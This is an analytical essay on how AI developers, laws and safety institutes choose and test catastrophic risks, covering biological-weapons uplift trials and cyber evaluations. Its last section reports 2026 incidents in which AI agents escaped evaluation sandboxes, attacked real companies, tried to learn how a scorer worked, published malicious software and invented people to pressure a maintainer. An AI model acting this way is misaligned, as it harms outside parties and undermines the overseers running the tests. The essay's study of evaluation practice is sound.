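Ministers can change what a government institute tests without any new evidence about the models. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, rather than on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, insisted that the institute's work would not change. That was partly true, as it has continued to study persuasion and loss of control.

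The American change went further. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The department also told the centre to assess foreign rivals' AI systems, including for covert influence. That September the centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which measured, among other things, how often they repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. The institute might never have built that test under its old mandate. Requiring risks to be "demonstrable" also sets a demanding standard for catastrophes, because the risks that are easiest to demonstrate are those that have already begun to cause harm.

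In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a voluntary framework in July 2025. It sets "red lines" for outcomes that developers must not allow and "yellow lines" as early warnings. Both kinds of line cover cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control. This list is closer to the European Code's than either is to Anthropic's four categories. The agreement across borders is mildly reassuring, though it would be more so if the two lists drew on separate evidence, and people in this field read many of the same papers.

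The lists compare as follows, going by the latest company frameworks, the two laws and the institutes' mandates and published work.

| Who | Weapons | Cyberattacks | Manipulation | Autonomy and AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, priority risks | Chemical, biological | Handled elsewhere | Not listed | Sabotage, automated research |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Chemical, biological; nuclear and radiological under research | Yes | Handled elsewhere | Self-improvement; autonomy and self-replication under research |
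| Google DeepMind | CBRN | Yes | Yes | Machine-learning research, misalignment |
| EU Code of Practice | CBRN | Yes | Yes | Loss of control |
| California's SB 53 | CBRN | Only without meaningful human oversight | Not listed | Serious crimes by an unsupervised model, evading control |
| Shanghai framework | Biological | Yes | Yes | Loss of control |
| UK AI Security Institute | Chemical, biological | Yes | Yes | Loss of control |
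| US centre, 2025 mandate | Chemical, biological | Yes | Foreign influence through rivals' models | Not named |

Everyone on the table includes biological weapons. Beyond that, the differences come at least partly from the rules.

### How the criteria shape the list

OpenAI's requirement that a danger be measurable affects which dangers get onto its list. OpenAI places nuclear weapons in a research category, even though few inventions could do more severe or more sudden harm. The company gives two kinds of reason for treating them differently from biological weapons. First, an attacker would face large physical barriers, such as obtaining fissile material, that a language model does little to remove. Second, much of the relevant knowledge is classified, so nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting.

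Only the first of these is reassuring. If the council had no practice locks, it couldn't measure how much the manual helps burglars, but the houses would be no safer. If a danger must be measurable to get onto the list, the choice of dangers depends partly on which methods evaluators happen to have, and a danger can be left off because evaluators lack the necessary knowledge or security clearances.

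OpenAI has a good argument for asking whether a danger is measurable before attaching a commitment to a test score. A company that promises to act when a model reaches a certain level, but can't tell when that has happened, has promised very little. It makes less sense to use measurability to decide which dangers to worry about, and a reader could easily mistake the list of three Tracked Categories for a list of those dangers.

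A danger can also stop being measurable. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning that models score so high that the tests no longer distinguish between them. Anthropic, which has no measurability criterion, kept the category and expressed less confidence in its rating. On a strict reading of OpenAI's rules, such a danger could be removed from the list unless someone built a harder test, just as models were becoming capable enough to make it a serious worry.

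Three of Anthropic's four categories of harm have no close precedent. No AI system has sabotaged its developer's safety research and brought on a catastrophe, automated research has never upset the balance of power, and nobody has released a new weapon worse than COVID-19. Anthropic's check against history doesn't rule these harms out, because Anthropic thinks there are specific reasons to expect AI to change the historical pattern.

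Those specific reasons amount to a threat model. Researchers have written about misaligned AI for years, so anyone who wants to argue for testing sabotage has plenty of material. There is no such material for a harm that has never happened and that no group of people has tried to work out. OpenAI's plausibility criterion has much the same effect, because it requires a causal pathway that somebody can already describe. Both rules help exclude frightening scenarios that have no support, but they also favour dangers with an established literature.

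The requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable tends to exclude slow harms. Suppose one use of AI would kill 3,000 people in a day, and another would kill 500 a year for twenty years. The second would kill more than three times as many people, but it could well fail to meet the requirement because people could in principle stop it in any given year. The rule makes some sense, since catching a problem before release matters less when there is time to respond. But it assumes that people will notice the deaths, trace them to AI and act. California's single-incident rule has a similar effect, since a hundred separate incidents that each killed 40 people would all fall below its threshold.

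The net-new criterion's fixed baseline is useful because it captures risk that accumulates across models. Suppose each of ten successive models raises a novice's chance of making a weapon by two percentage points. Each seems to add little compared with the model before it, but the tenth has added 20 points compared with the tools of 2021. Anthropic deals with this by assessing both the risk its models add to what other developers' models already pose and the risk if every developer had models and practices like its own. A company that reported only the first could truthfully say at every release that it had added little risk.

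### One attack, different verdicts

Suppose a criminal gang uses an AI model to shut down several hundred hospitals in a week, demanding a ransom, and 2,000 patients die.

This attack falls within one of OpenAI's Tracked Categories. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyber includes models that automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, and the company would count 2,000 deaths as severe harm. Google DeepMind lists cyberattacks under misuse. The attack also fits the European Code, which covers models that make it easier for criminals to carry out large-scale attacks on critical systems.

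Whether a gang's use of a model to attack hospitals fits the definition of a catastrophic risk in California's SB 53 depends on how closely the gang supervised the model. If its members directed the model step by step, the attack would fall outside the definition, however many people died. The attack would probably meet the definition if they gave the model a list of hospitals and left it to work unsupervised.

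Anthropic's four categories do not cover a criminal gang using AI to attack hospitals. The company handles cyberattacks separately, through a team that monitors how people use AI models to carry them out. Its criteria could support that choice. Criminals already attack hospitals without AI, and past attacks have not come close to the global catastrophes that Anthropic puts first. Defenders also see attacks all the time, so they may get some warning as the attacks get worse, which weakens the case for relying on prevention.

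But the same criteria could support the opposite choice. Anthropic makes an exception to its historical check when there are specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern. OpenAI now says that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. That seems to be such a reason. Applying the criteria takes enough judgement that two careful people could disagree about the hospital attack.

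All these verdicts concern the same gang, model and deaths. A developer that followed only Anthropic's list could accurately report that its model posed none of the listed dangers, without having checked whether the model could help with this attack.

### The case for a short list

Developers have reasonable grounds for not testing every danger. Anthropic argues that it can develop robust safeguards better by concentrating on a few risks than by spreading its staff across many. OpenAI says it sets a high bar for which risks it tests so that the most severe ones get attention in proportion to their size. OpenAI also releases models more often than it used to, which leaves less time for each round of testing.

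Examining a threat model in depth takes a lot of work. Anthropic's August 2026 report ran to 186 pages on four threat models. Even so, the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of the automatic filters against chemical and biological misuse. If that can happen in one of the areas that gets the most attention, a company with thirty priorities would probably have worse gaps and find fewer of them.

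Safeguards built for one danger can also help with another. Anthropic expects that the filters it developed for known chemical and biological weapons could be used against new ones. It also hopes that its work on sabotage will give it early experience with problems that more capable models will raise. These benefits mostly apply to dangers that resemble those already on the list, since a filter that detects questions about pathogens won't do much to stop a model from tampering with research.

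The argument for depth is a good one for any single company. It is weaker as a defence of the whole industry, because if every developer leaves out the same danger to focus on others, nobody tests for it in depth. It also gives no reason to think that the companies picked the right few dangers. To show that, they would need some way of finding dangers that nobody has listed yet. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and most scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks.

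A company could test for only a few dangers and still publish the ones it rejected, with the criterion each one failed. OpenAI's Research Categories partly do this. A fuller record would show outsiders whether a danger was missing because the company judged it unlikely, because it had no way to test for it, or because nobody had thought of it.

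## Biological weapons: which attacker and which obstacle the tests assume

Companies, legislators and government testers worry about biological weapons, but they don't all have the same attack in mind. Anyone designing a test has to decide who the attacker is, whether the weapon already exists, what obstacle the attacker faces, and what kind of AI model might help. Two teams that make different choices can get opposite results, and both can be right about the attack they assumed.

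Some tests assume the attacker is a novice, and others assume a team with expert help. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* collects the descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' policies. Amazon's policy refers to "a non-subject matter expert", and the policy of G42, an Emirati company, refers to someone with only introductory experience of biology. Microsoft's covers both medium-skilled people and experts with doctorates. At least three of the policies don't describe the attacker.

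A known weapon uses an agent that people have already identified, so the attacker can try to follow what others have done. An attacker who wants a novel weapon has to design it and then find out whether it works. Anthropic's risk categories pair individuals and small groups of limited means with known weapons, and better-resourced teams with novel ones. This pairing makes sense because a beginner is unlikely to invent a new pathogen, but it leaves out the trained biologist who wants to make a known weapon and is stuck on one step.

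Attackers could be held back by a lack of information, skill or equipment. Much of the argument is about tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words, such as how to tell by eye whether the cells in a dish are healthy. A chatbot could help attackers a great deal if they lack information, but it may not help much if they lack manual skill in the lab.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) treats chatbots and specialised biological tools as two separate threat models. A chatbot explains things and helps with plans, while a biological tool, trained on data such as protein or DNA sequences, predicts or designs biological structures. Nearly all the published trials with human participants concern chatbots.

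### Could a chatbot help someone plan?

In an early trial published in 2023, Soice and colleagues had three groups of three or four students with no scientific training use chatbots to help plan a biological attack. The researchers concluded that such models would make agents capable of causing a pandemic "widely accessible", even to people with little or no laboratory training. But the trial had no comparison group that used only the internet, so nobody could tell how much the chatbots added to what the students might have found with a search engine.

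Two trials in 2024 compared people who had a language model and the internet with people who had only the internet. RAND, an American research organisation, recruited 45 people with varying knowledge of biology and of language models, and randomly assigned groups of them to one condition or the other. The groups with the model did not write significantly better plans for a biological attack. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 people, half with doctorates in biology and half undergraduates, and also found no statistically significant uplift.

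Both results apply to a threat model in which attackers fail because they can't gather enough information to make a good plan. They are some evidence that the chatbots of the time added little to what a search engine could provide for planning. Neither team asked anyone to do laboratory work, so the results don't show whether a chatbot could help with it. Trials this small can also miss a moderate uplift, so a finding of "no significant uplift" doesn't rule one out.

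Peppin and colleagues note that the consultancy Gryphon Scientific took part in most of these early studies. It worked on both 2024 trials and on a test of Claude 3, for which Anthropic reported "minor uplift" without full details. Tests that share an adviser may also share a threat model, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the tests were independent.

Their main objection is that tests of access to information skip most of the steps in an attack. An attacker also has to turn an idea into a living agent, grow and test it, and release it. In 2024 Peppin and colleagues knew of no study that connected better information with success at any of these later steps. They cited estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. They recommended that evaluators analyse every step. Several of them work for the AI developers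 Cohere and Mistral, which have an interest in the answer, but the point is sound because, as the water plant example showed, a big improvement at one step may add little to the risk if the later steps are hard enough.

But the lack of studies on the later steps also means nobody has shown that they would stop an attacker with a good adviser. Although 30,000 people are a small share of humanity, that is still a large number if one attacker is enough.

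### Testing practical know-how

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test covers troubleshooting in a virology laboratory, an obstacle that general information doesn't remove. Each of its 322 questions describes a laboratory problem to solve, often with an image, and SecureBio tried to write questions that nobody could answer by looking them up. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities, according to *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review for the research institute Epoch AI. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, scored 48.3 per cent.

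The experts' low score is partly due to the test's format. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, explain that test-takers had to select every correct statement from a list of four to ten, and that the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question. A model that beats them has beaten specialists working quickly and alone, which is still impressive, but a virologist with a week and colleagues to consult might do much better.

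The test assumes an attacker who has started work, run into trouble and needs the sort of advice an experienced virologist could give in writing. It covers the part of tacit knowledge that experts can put into words when asked the right question, but not what Ho and Berg call somatic tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing the work with their hands. It also assumes that the attacker can describe the problem well enough to get a useful answer. Experts wrote the questions in technical language, and a novice might not know that anything had gone wrong. A high score is therefore more worrying if the feared attacker has some training than if they are a beginner.

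Other question sets are less closely connected to any attack. In one part of LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks, models must find errors that its makers inserted into published laboratory protocols. Ho and Berg point out that a real attacker could read the correct protocol. They estimate that automatically graded question sets made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's biology evaluations in mid-2025, half of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Apart from the virology test, models had already saturated most of the public question sets. Ho and Berg consider a poor score good evidence that a model adds little risk, but they find a good score highly ambiguous.

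### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of proof

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with safeguards it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. These include stronger protection against theft of the model and filters that block dangerous answers in real time. Anthropic meant them for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons of mass destruction.

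One of the tests behind the decision was another planning exercise. Participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had the internet, and others had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. Specialists at the consultancy Deloitte marked the plans. According to Anthropic, the internet group scored 25 per cent and the Opus 4 group 63 per cent, or 2.53 times as much. That was below the threshold Anthropic had set of 2.8 times, or a score of 70 per cent, and every participant made critical errors. But the Opus 4 group's score had a margin of 13 points either way, and the top of that range, 76 per cent, was above the threshold.

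Anthropic activated the safeguards for Opus 4 as a precaution because, in its words, "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". It did not claim to have shown that the model was dangerous. This approach puts the burden of proof on the claim that the model is safe. If a company added safeguards only after someone had shown that a model was dangerous, the same 63 per cent result would not have led it to add them.

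The choice of rule also determines whether a company benefits from a poor test. A company that has to rule out danger must add safeguards when its results are too noisy to interpret, so it has a reason to pay for a bigger trial. If it only has to add safeguards once danger is proven, it can release the model on the same noisy results, which gives it a reason to keep the trial small.

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* gives the main argument for precaution, which is that wrongly clearing a model could do far more harm than wrongly restricting one. But restrictions also do harm, much of it to researchers with no bad intentions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* mentions captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by studying toxic components of snake venom. A filter that blocks every question about toxins might also block work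 on new drugs of this kind.

As models improve, the available tests may no longer be able to rule anything out. Anthropic warned in early 2026 that this might soon happen with its next threshold. By then it had also stopped running the planning trial on its best models. It gave the stronger safeguards to all models at least as capable as Opus 4 and kept the expensive trial for weaker models that might not need those safeguards. This is a reasonable way to spend a testing budget, but a company that presumes a model is dangerous has less reason to find out how dangerous it is. In February 2026, Anthropic was still citing Opus 4's result from the previous year as the evidence for Opus 4.6.

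The safeguards also depend on a threat model. Anthropic expects that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it worries most about jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) that work on many questions without making the answers worse. It gives less priority to tricks that work only briefly, though it acknowledges that a novice might get a detailed plan in one sitting and carry it out without further help. The assumption fits a novice better than the biologist stuck on one step, who might need only one good answer.

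### Two trials with novices

In February 2026, two teams published studies of novices with very different results. Both gave participants leading language models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so model quality is unlikely to explain the difference.

Zhang and colleagues, mostly from the company Scale AI and SecureBio, used only computer-based tasks. Ten people without science backgrounds answered written questions, sometimes with language models and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer tasks under one condition or the other, with up to 13 hours allowed for some tasks. Overall, novices' accuracy was about 5 per cent without models and just over 17 per cent with them, or roughly three and a half times as high. The study's reported figure of 4.16 times is an odds ratio.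 On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1 per cent without models and 27.7 per cent with them, above the experts' 22.2 per cent.

This is strong evidence for the threat model in which attackers lack specialist information. One exception was a long virology task for which the organisers gave participants the key scientific paper. People with models scored 53 per cent and people without them 58. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because participants no longer had to find the information and only had to read it. An error in the instructions and some refusals by the models make this result less reliable. But if Zhang and colleagues are right, models may be much less help to an attacker who already knows what to read.

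Models often did better alone than with a novice. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49 per cent by itself, while novices with models averaged 25 per cent. An evaluator who tests only the model assumes the attacker will ask the right questions and recognise the right answers, which these novices often didn't do. That could change as people get more practice, or as models need less help from them.

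The other study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), was a laboratory trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. The research organisation Active Site ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over eight weeks of four-hour sessions. Everyone had a fully equipped laboratory, safety training and a list of goals, but no instructions for reaching them. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use language models without their usual safety filters. The main measure was whether people completed three tasks that together stand in for making a virus: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

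Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three tasks, and so did five of the 76 without.

This appears to confirm the view that laboratory skill is the obstacle, and some of the details support that view. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show people what to do with their hands. People with access to the models found them less useful by the eighth week than in the second, while those without access came to think the models would have helped more than they had at first thought.

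The null result is only weak evidence that models don't help, because fewer people succeeded than Hong and colleagues had planned for. They had expected success rates of about 19 per cent in the internet group and 40 per cent in the group with models. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. At 21 of the 22 stages they tracked, more people in the group with models got that far. When they pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have reduced success somewhat or more than doubled it, though an improvement was more likely. The top of that range is just below Anthropic's 2.8, but Anthropic's figure compares marks for written plans rather than success in the lab.

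The results across tasks don't fully fit the sceptics' account either. In the internet group, 55 per cent managed to grow cells, as did 69 per cent of the group with models, although specialists had expected this task to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. Far fewer people succeeded at assembling DNA, where they had to choose the right components and the models often recommended the wrong ones. At least part of the difficulty there was bad information, which a better model could correct. The trial began in June 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then.

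The two studies are therefore compatible. Models from mid-2025 made novices much better at answering hard biology questions but did not clearly make them better at laboratory work. Zhang and colleagues go further than their evidence when they suggest that models may be lowering the barrier of tacit technical knowledge, because nobody in their study did laboratory work. They acknowledge that it is an open question how their results carry over to a laboratory.

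### What would convince a sceptic?

People who doubt the danger often object that attackers need hands-on skill and a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire without attracting attention. In mid-2025, Ho and Berg found that companies' tests addressed neither objection fully. They also thought the sceptics might be overstating the importance of hands-on skill, since expert discussions of the risk don't put it ahead of other obstacles. Many people already have access to the equipment through their work.

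The Active Site trial partly tests the first objection, but not the second. It was easier than a real attempt because its organisers supplied the laboratory and the materials, and participants did not have to join the separate tasks into a complete project. But it was also harder, because participants could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and they had eight weeks, while a determined attacker might have a year. Nobody knows how these differences balance out, so the 5 per cent success rate is not a reliable estimate of how many novice attackers would succeed.

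Ho and Berg concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They also thought Anthropic had been largely justified in activating its safeguards. These positions are consistent because the evidence was also too weak to rule out the danger, and an attack might happen while a company waits for better evidence.

They also complained that outsiders could not check the most important tests. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4 described a fivefold improvement in the planning trial as a sign of significant additional risk. The internet group scored 25 per cent, so a fivefold improvement would require a score of 125 per cent. There may be a sensible explanation, such as a marking scheme that goes above 100, but Anthropic had not published one. Some secrecy is necessary because a detailed marking scheme for a weapons plan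 could help an attacker, but the range of possible scores could hardly do so.

SecureBio, which makes question sets, defends them as one tier in a hierarchy of evidence. Theoretical arguments are at the bottom, followed by tests of the model on a computer, then trials with people in real laboratories, and finally actual attacks and near misses. A question set costs tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop, and evaluators can reuse it on every new model for much less. A good laboratory trial costs millions and takes so long that new models may appear before it ends. SecureBio proposes running a few large trials, finding out which test questions correspond to the points where AI helped or failed people, and using those questions to estimate the effect of later models.

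That would be a real improvement, because it would replace an assumption about which questions matter with a measurement. But it would still depend on the trial's choice of attacker. Questions that predict how well a model helps an undergraduate may not predict how well it helps a professional virologist. SecureBio recognises that decision-makers may dismiss even a good trial if its participants don't match the attackers they fear. It guesses that the first attackers will be people who could almost have carried out an attack without AI.

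SecureBio also values question sets because they can help rule danger out. If a model does badly despite a serious effort at elicitation, it probably lacks the knowledge. This was a good reason to use them when models did badly. But models now beat experts on the hardest public virology test, so the scores mostly serve as warnings, and the ambiguity Ho and Berg describe applies to them.

### Novel weapons and a revised threshold

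Trials with novices provide little evidence about Anthropic's second weapons category, in which a capable team develops something new. In February 2026, this category covered only weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Anthropic judged at the time that Opus 4.6 could not yet give such teams the help they would need, and rated the risk as low but with substantial uncertainty.

Anthropic has since changed the threshold. The new wording appears in the August risk report but dates from 26 May, when Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). A model now meets the threshold if it can stand in for scarce human expertise, so that a well-resourced team could use it to take a novel weapon all the way from design to deployment without recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, as the team would otherwise have to. The policy gives the example of a programme with millions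 of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities. It compares the model with the best AI available in 2023. The weapon need only be capable of harm comparable to that of COVID-19.

The new version is stricter in that a weapon no longer has to be far worse than COVID-19 to count, but it is looser in another respect. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that it considers only whether a model can replace scarce experts and excludes other ways the model might help. A team might already have its specialist but lack, for example, the time to work through thousands of possible designs. A model that did this work would make the attack more likely without replacing anyone.

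The policy describes scarce expertise as "currently the primary barrier" to novel weapons. That may well be true, but evaluators who use the threshold take it as given.

Anthropic later judged another model, Claude Mythos 5.1, to be below the revised threshold. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, notes that the company's tests also assess whether a model can meaningfully accelerate expert researchers, a broader criterion than whether it can replace them. The review also points out that the decision depended heavily on labor-intensive evaluations. The verdict doesn't show whether Mythos 5.1 would also have been below the February threshold.

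Ho and Berg mention the argument that chatbots mainly spread existing abilities to more people, while specialised design tools could make the worst attacks worse. In 2024 Peppin and colleagues judged these tools too limited to pose an immediate risk, but that judgement is now old. In August 2026 a Stanford team reported that it had used a generative model to design a synthetic virus, according to *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026). Bettelheim and Owens also cite researchers who warn that developers often release new biological models without basic safety assessments. A chatbot could show no dangerous capability in any of this section's tests and still help a team use an untested design tool.

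There is now a little evidence about who tries to use AI for biological weapons work. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and includes five cases that could have supported the development of biological weapons. In two of them, according to Bettelheim and Owens, researchers wanted Claude's help with experiments to enhance dangerous viruses. Anthropic could not be sure of anyone's intentions and did not take the cases as a sign of imminent attack, but it associated them with "state actors of concern" who regularly get round its access controls.

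Anthropic describes only five cases, chosen because they were notable and new, so they can't show how often beginners try. But the people in them sound more like the expert-backed team than the beginner, and both trials published in February 2026 recruited beginners.

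## Cyberattacks: tests that assumed the model would remain a tool

In the biology trials, the attacker is a person and the model gives advice, but in cybersecurity a model can carry out the attack itself, because most of the work is typing commands into a computer. Evaluators can therefore choose between a threat model in which a criminal or a spy picks the target and uses the model as a tool, and one in which an AI agent attacks something nobody told it to attack.

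The first threat model requires testing how much a model can do once someone points it at a target, and the second also requires testing what the model will attack unasked. The best-known cyber tests use the first threat model, and until the summer of 2026 the people who ran them mostly assumed that the second didn't apply to the tests themselves.

### Why evaluators remove the safeguards

Capture-the-flag tasks suit the first threat model well. The evaluator sets the goal, as an attacker would, and the target is a deliberately flawed system. A cyber range is a larger version, a simulated network in which the agent has to complete a long series of steps.

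As in other capability tests, evaluators remove safeguards. Here they switch off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also gave agents access to the open internet, since a capable human attacker would have it. OpenAI let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow. Each of these choices brings the score closer to the model's real limit, and has no other effect if the model is only a tool.

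Evaluators who remove an agent's safeguards and tell it to break into something rely on it to attack only the target they gave it, to solve the exercise roughly as they intended, and to give up if it can't. The council in the lockpicking example didn't have to worry about break-ins during its test, because a manual can't pick a lock by itself.

### Would attackers bother?

Some critics thought these tests made models look more dangerous than they were. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), who worked at the networking company Cisco, argue that a benchmark measures only part of what a risk estimate needs. In the formula given earlier, a benchmark helps estimate the chance of completing a step, but gives little information about how many people will attempt the attack or how much harm they would do. They expect attackers to adopt AI when it cuts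 their costs, lets them hit many victims at once, requires little expertise, or helps them get past defences.

Their main example is phishing. Language models are good at writing the fraudulent messages it relies on, yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing reports in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Another group's count of attacks fell suddenly that spring, when a provider of free domain names shut down. If the shutdown reduced phishing and language models didn't increase it, writing probably wasn't what limited the number of attacks. Lukošiūtė and Swanda concede that attackers may have been slow to adopt the new tools. They also cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, a test of how convincing a model's emails are uses the wrong proxy.

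Lukošiūtė and Swanda's case study covered a use that developers had already seen, in which an attacker asks a chatbot for technical help during an attack. They wrote 100 questions in the style of a working attacker, because existing tests tended to involve either autonomous hacking or crude requests, such as how to make money with ransomware. The models usually complied, but their answers were only moderately accurate. The researchers rated the risk from this use as moderate, because the help gave attackers a limited advantage and had limited potential for harm.

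That rating is now old, and it was narrow even when new, since none of the 100 questions dealt with getting into a network or moving between machines inside it. The broader criticism still holds for human attackers, but costs and gains matter only to someone who has chosen to attack. In the incidents of summer 2026 nobody had chosen to attack, so even a perfectly realistic model of criminals would not have predicted them.

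### The summer of 2026

The first incident to become public happened during a run of ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find flaws in software and turn them into working attacks. OpenAI ran it without its usual classifiers, in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) that were supposed to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had escaped the sandboxes and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

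Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, although OpenAI at first thought they were looking for the answers. They could already work out the answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

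Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no model had ever solved 198 of them, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. The score would have been a poor guide to what the agents did, because an agent that submitted a flag it had worked out from public code would have passed, while one that broke into another company but never submitted anything would have failed.

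OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it, according to OpenAI's technical report. Suspicious traffic is probably less alarming when it comes from a hacking test.

OpenAI has since blocked the test, shut down the research model that drove the attack, and strengthened its sandboxes. It now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or evaluation, and it is training models to stop when a task is broken. It also changed its threat model, and the technical report advises organisations to stop assuming that sophisticated cyber operations "require continuous human direction".

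OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes capture-the-flag exercises that an outside partner had built to measure Claude's offensive skills on fictional networks. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner.

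In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and carried on after recognising the company was real. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library, and 15 real systems installed it. In a third, an internal research model broke into an unrelated company's systems and stopped when it concluded they were real. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, that its first search had missed.

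Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out new rules for the company and its partners. Cyber tests should have no internet access by default. Evaluators should check beforehand that the sandbox is sealed and the task is solvable, and monitor each run as it happens. Prompts should state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts ("You do not have internet access"). A false statement can mislead the model, as it may have done here. An instruction still applies if the sandbox is not fully sealed, and evaluators can see whether the model obeys it.

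AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. It was comparing an old cyber range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. In ten runs, agents acted against real people and organisations. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) notes that nine of those ten were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5. In the worst run, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

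Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. AISI's *Incident Report* plainly states the assumption behind this: for models with alignment training, "it was not clear that such instructions were necessary". AISI was already aware of the second threat model, having published a benchmark in March that tests whether agents can break out of sandboxes, but it had not yet reconsidered open internet access in its cyber tests in response. Staff must now justify such access each time. They are also adding live monitoring and checks that tasks are solvable, and they plan future tests on the assumption that a capable model may exceed its remit.

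Legislators had made a similar assumption. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress on 23 July, would require developers to report certain dangerous events only if they occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the draft was dated 13 July, before anyone had disclosed the break-in. The bill's sponsors cited the OpenAI incident as a reason to pass it, even though the incident happened during a structured test.

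### A security lapse or misalignment?

Anthropic initially saw its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Its models had been asked to attack something and told that they were in a simulation, so they treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. A human contractor given the same false briefing might have made the same mistake, at least for a while. Properly sealing the network would have prevented all three incidents.

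Others saw misalignment from the start. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, cited the OpenAI case as proof that AI systems can do harm against their operators' intent. By August OpenAI was also calling its agents' actions misaligned. The best evidence of this misalignment is what the agents wrote as they worked. Wijk and colleagues found agents that joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their task. Other agents read the same message board, called the activity unethical and refused to take part, so the setting didn't make the attack inevitable.

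Out-Law reports a third reading, in which some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show off the models' power. That does not fit well with the order of events, because Hugging Face had announced the break-in five days before OpenAI identified its models as the source.

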